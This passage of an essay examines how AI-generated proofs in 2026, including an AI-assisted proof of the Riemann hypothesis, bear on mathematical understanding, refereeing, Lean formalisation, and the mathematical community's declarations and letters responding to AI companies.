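| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
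| Differences again | 6, 6 |

The last row stays at 6, which is 1 × 2 × 3. Gowers noticed that the same happens with other powers. Fourth powers settle at 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 after four rounds. He learned a lot from trying to prove the theorem, though he didn't succeed and Leonhard Euler had dealt with the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. If a machine had answered his question at once, he would have had no reason to write out the rows.

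*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the letter that Gowers declined to sign, rests on a similar view of mathematics. Tao (2026) posted it on behalf of himself and 24 other Fields medallists, who describe solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put in textbooks. The medallists worry that companies will produce solutions without the new ideas or the later work on them.

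In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could settle any problem a mathematician typed in, which Enayat recalls in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026). Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop methods, concepts and connections between subjects while looking for proofs. Unlike PYTHIAGORA, the AI systems of 2026 give proofs as well as answers, so people can still look for the methods afterwards.

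### Whether an unread proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede apply this view to the word "proof". They argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable because its purpose is to give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but each could in principle check the argument alone. By this standard, De Toffoli and Duede judge the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis an empty triumph.

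The strongest reply is that the theorem holds whatever people call the text that proves it. Hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer need the assumption, and a mathematician can cite them without reading any Lean. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians already use theorems they have never fully understood, so he sees formally verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since people use or study many things they don't fully understand.

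Mathematicians also rely on one another's word more than the ideal suggests. Fukui cites Melvyn Nathanson's opinion that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Anyone with a suitable computer can recheck a Lean proof, while most readers could not check a long paper outside their field. They still have to trust the checker and the people who vetted the statement, but not the person who found the proof.

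Making intelligibility part of the definition creates another difficulty. Suppose a number theorist spends 2027 working through the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof and comes to understand it. On De Toffoli and Duede's account, the hypothesis might then go from unproved to proved without anyone adding a mathematical step. It seems clearer to say that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem in November 2026 and that people did not yet understand why it was true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a similar remark by Kevin Buzzard, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

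This doesn't affect Thurston's argument, because he was describing what mathematicians should value, not what they should call a proof. Nguyen compares hard theorems to the problem of finding longitude, which once took exceptional skill and now takes only a satellite receiver. The comparison works for an engineer who only needs to know that a formula is correct, but less well for the young Gowers, who would have gained little from learning only that a theorem was true.

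### Explanation after discovery

People may not need to understand a proof at the moment someone finds it. In his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Tao (2026) published as *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao divides the solution of a problem into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. People or machines verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians referee it, absorb it and use it in their own work.
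5. The result enters the standard theory of the subject, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. Emmy Noether's treatment of Lasker's theorem, whose original proof ran 98 pages, is a good example. AI systems depend on this work too, since they learned from mathematics that people had spent centuries simplifying.

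A machine could help with explanation, but Tao thinks it could also write too smoothly. When people find a step hard, they usually show it by apologising, stating an unusually careful lemma or changing notation, and an experienced reader takes this as a sign to slow down. If a machine polishes every paragraph equally, the proof may be hard to learn from even though it is easy to read. Tao says he learned Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by fighting through Bourgain's papers as a frustrated young mathematician. This is one very able reader's experience, and other students may have given up.

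Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, add a practical reason for wanting an explanation. A single wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the proof has a clear strategy, mathematicians can often repair the mistake and keep the rest. The strategy also helps them judge whether the argument would work in another setting. Using Lean removes most of the need for repairs, but it doesn't show where else a method would be useful.

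Tao suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on their result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Under this rule, Alpöge should have waited, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his own argument. But volunteers could check the proof, colleagues could rewrite it and specialists could begin to explain it only because he released it. A rule that distinguished between releasing a proof and claiming full credit for it would protect readers without delaying them.

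### Whether digestion can keep up

Tao expects bottlenecks at every stage. Machines may find proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs may pile up faster than people can write them up, referee them or work them into the theory. He calls this a change from proof scarcity to proof abundance.

There is some evidence of a backlog, though it is thin. By August 2026 the online database of Erdős problems contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves. *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who has worked for years on the unique games conjecture, reacted to OpenAI's release of 6 October. She immediately read the release's papers on the conjecture and complained of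 incomprehensible constructions, vague reasoning and baffling citations.

Other cases show how quickly people can work when they want to. McBurnett lists what people produced within ten days of the Riemann proof. Besides the shorter Lean versions, there was a 45-page outline of the proof by Michael Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that marks the steps taken on trust, both written with help from AI. About ninety people and their coding agents also formalised Alessandro Masullo's rival manuscript. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis it was meant to prove.

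AI can therefore speed up digestion as well as discovery, but this may not shrink the backlog. Suppose mathematicians produce 20 important proofs a week and digest 15, so the backlog grows by five. If AI makes both ten times faster, the backlog grows by 50 a week. To keep up, mathematicians have to speed up digestion more than discovery or be selective about what they digest. They have always been selective, and many of the unread proofs won't matter much, but someone has to look at a proof to find out whether it is worth digesting.

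AI may be better at explanation than the October papers suggest. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which experts judged AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and writing. For seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that needed minor revisions at most, usually at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But each problem's contributor already knew a solution, so AI systems may not do as well at explaining proofs that nobody has found before.

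The mathematician David Bessis worries more about people's motives for digesting proofs than about their ability to do so. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that announcing a solution to a big problem brings attention, and asked what incentive anyone has to "sort out the mess" afterwards. Mathematicians have given most of their prizes and jobs to people who prove theorems first. Collas makes the same complaint in economic terms, saying that the companies get the publicity while researchers are left with the slow, unpaid work of reading, repairing and teaching.

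Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect the incentives to change. In an essay that McBurnett quotes, they imagine a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive who can make as much of it as they like, and gold is no longer worth fighting over. Similarly, if machines make theorems plentiful, mathematicians may start to earn recognition for explaining, teaching and judging them. Etingof has worked part-time for Anthropic since July 2026, though he notes that his views predate the job. The prediction is plausible in the long run, but universities change their hiring rules slowly, and a young mathematician who spends 2027 explaining other people's proofs may have to apply for jobs under the current rules.

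### Checking without understanding

Fukui thinks referees do several jobs at once and that machines can take over one of them. Once people have settled on a statement, a program can check whether a proof establishes it. Human judgement is still needed before the proof, to choose the right formal statement, and after it, to work out why the theorem is true.

Refereeing is also more recent than many people suppose. The Royal Society began commissioning written reports in the 1830s, and *Nature* did not require them for every paper until 1973. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) similarly argues that mathematicians may have relied on proofs mainly because they had no other way to check intuitions on a large scale. If so, handing the checking to machines need not threaten what they care about most.

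Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to search for a mistake but advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. When he did so with the help of AI, he had to write down a claim he had passed over in his manuscript, and saw that he had never proved it. Formalising the argument showed him where his own understanding had failed, as well as whether the proof was correct.

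Checking and understanding are harder to separate when nobody has already vetted the statement. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalise it as the claim that for any number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2. This version allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who understood the conjecture would notice the slip.

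This danger did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had put the statement in Mathlib long before Alpöge proved it. Less famous problems often have no such statement, and new theories may need dozens of new definitions, each of which could contain a similar slip. Fukui calls the choice of statement "the real review". So machines can take over checking the steps, but people need to understand a good deal before they can rely on the result.

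### Concepts that suit people

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that people could understand a machine's proof if they had enough time. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that mathematicians choose concepts that suit human psychology, and compares his own solution to a competition problem with one from Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof.

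The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the largest number that divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. This happens only when a = b = 1.

AlphaProof looked at remainders after division by ab + 1. If a = 2 and b = 7, for example, ab + 1 is 15:

| n | 2ⁿ + 7 | 7ⁿ + 2 | Does 15 divide both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 345 | Yes |
| 4 | 23 | 2,403 | No |
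| 7 | 135 | 823,545 | Yes |
| 8 | 263 | 5,764,803 | No |

The remainders repeat every four steps, so 15 divides both numbers again at n = 11, 15 and so on, but not at n = 12 or 16. The largest common divisor therefore never becomes constant.

Venkatesh instead looked at remainders after division by a prime, which in this example could be 3 or 5. He does this by reflex in number theory because it saves him "time and memory space". With a prime, he can add, multiply and divide remainders much as he learned to do with ordinary numbers at school. Dividing remainders can fail with a number that isn't prime, such as 15. Both 3 × 1 and 3 × 6 leave remainder 3 after division by 15, so someone who knows only the remainder can't undo the multiplication by 3. AlphaProof has different limits on time and memory, and there was no particular reason for it to use primes.

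This supports the idea that limited memory shaped the concepts people use. But it is a leading mathematician's account of his own thinking, and the eye-tracking experiments showed that such accounts aren't always reliable. The example is also mild, since Venkatesh says that a trained number theorist can easily move between the two approaches. Although the machine's use of ab + 1 was unusual for Venkatesh, people who solved the same problem, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, also used it.

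Venkatesh's example of a truly opaque proof is an older one, in which William McCune's program OTTER showed that a single equation is enough to define a group. The proof takes about thirty lines, and Venkatesh challenges readers to work out how each of the first three lines leads to the next. Smaller steps would each be easier to follow, but they would make the proof too long to manage.

### The oracle limit

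In logic, an oracle is an imaginary device that immediately answers any question of a certain kind. Barkeshli and colleagues use "the oracle limit" in discussing AI that approaches this ideal. They compare a system that explores mathematics by itself to an unmanned probe on a new planet. The probe can't send back everything it finds, so it needs some way to pick out what the people at home would want to know.

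People could read only a tiny part of what such a machine might report. Someone reading one statement every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would read about 2.5 billion. Joining ten statements in pairs, as in the earlier example, produces about ten million billion statements by the fourth round, which would take four million such lifetimes to read. But nearly all of them would be worthless, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the example silly. People already manage well enough knowing only a small part of human mathematics, so being unable to read everything does little harm if the machine chooses well.

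Barkeshli and colleagues want a discovery program to select a few especially interesting results and give reasons for its choices. One possible reason is that a theorem shortens many other proofs. This is easy to measure, but it may favour results that are useful only to machines. For example, the lemmas that shortened Wolfram's 307-step proof did not make it clearer to people. It is therefore important that Barkeshli and colleagues also include human evaluation among the tests.

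They are optimistic because mathematics is vast and computers have limits too, so people will always have directions that no machine has explored. This is probably true, but a direction may be unexplored because it is dull, and once a person finds an interesting one, a machine could follow and quickly overtake them.

A single result could also be too large to understand. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, imagines that the shortest proof of an important conjecture is 10 billion lines long, which would take more than 3,000 years to read at ten seconds a line. Ruelle feared something similar. But a first proof can be far longer than necessary, as the rewriting of the Riemann proof showed. Mathematicians with a 10-billion-line proof would have good reason to keep looking for a shorter one, because nobody could check every shorter candidate to rule one out.

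### What mathematicians have asked for

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics grew out of a September 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. According to The Next Web, a working group of 17 people spent eight months on it. They published it in June 2026 with 23 recommendations for mathematicians, mathematical organisations, funders and policymakers, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Tao discusses several of the recommendations to individual mathematicians:

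- They should disclose which AI systems and other software they used.
- They should make results easier to review, with precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.
- They should give credit and responsibility to people and not to machines.
- They should make an effort to find and credit the earlier work behind a result.

The working group also objects to the use of AI for warfare and mass surveillance, and it warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). That warning looks dated after the autumn's results, but most of the recommendations matter more if the abilities are real. One recommendation is to consider whether preserving the declaration's values may be worth a delay in results. Bachman objects that the declaration barely addresses proofs that people could never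 understand, where no delay would help.

The Fields medallists published their letter on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The signatories include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, James Maynard and Maryna Viazovska. They complain of rushed announcements, poor write-ups and missing credit, and want mathematicians, companies and society to address these problems urgently, but they make almost no specific demands. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published, finds it unsurprising that companies have commercial goals, and points out that mathematicians themselves have for years rewarded people for producing as many papers as possible. Doğan thinks 25 of the most respected people in the field missed an opportunity to push universities and journals to change this.

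The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence gave more specific advice on 29 September, when it advised companies not to test advanced problems on internal models that outsiders can't use. It also wanted them to stop using results as marketing and to publish the name of the model, the prompts, the cost and the failures. These details help people judge what a model can do and see how many attempts each success took. They matter little for whether a proof is correct, which anyone can check without the company's help.

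### How AI companies answered

OpenAI had already followed some of the Leiden recommendations in August, when it announced solutions to ten open problems. Collas reports that it supplied Lean proofs and did not claim human authorship. It also conceded that a technology company could not answer the wider questions alone. But the manuscripts named none of the people who helped write them, so a mathematician with a question had nobody to contact. Collas thinks this met the declaration's wording but missed its purpose.

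OpenAI said that its October release drew on the Advisory Group's advice. It did disclose that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one attempt in eleven led to a result in the release. But it used an internal model, which the group had advised against. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Tao reposted the statement on his blog. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University was less critical. She expects AI to help with problems that were previously out of reach, but wants companies to publish in a way that lets others check, understand and continue the work.

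Ten days after the release, OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). In September it had withdrawn its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised it, Сизов (2026) reports in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*. The money could help if it pays people to digest proofs. It would do less to address the complaint about who decides which problems to attack and when to announce the answers.

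Anthropic's handling of the Riemann proof partly fits the recommendations. The first release had no readable account, but Anthropic employees published a shorter version with a reading guide within a week. Nguyen's defence of machine proofs is a personal view, not a statement from Google DeepMind.

### How many mathematicians agree

The signatures show that many mathematicians are worried. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Leiden Declaration had more than 3,000 signatures by late August, and its *Signatories* page later listed 4,487. The medallists' letter had more than 7,200 after five days. We can't tell from these numbers what share of mathematicians agree, because people who disagree have nothing to sign, and some who share the concerns may dislike the wording. Gowers, for example, published his reasons for not signing.

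*From Solvers to Research* (2026) collects the views of leading mathematicians from interviews, lectures and essays. The selection is not meant as an estimate of opinion in the field. Several of them use AI but worry about its effects. Martin Hairer, for example, signed the letter, but he also recommends that people who write with AI check its output as an opponent would, trace its sources, and rewrite the text in their own words.

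Views have also changed quickly. In an interview published in December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. Nine months later he signed a letter stating that AI could solve major open problems in many fields. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months before he signed the letter.
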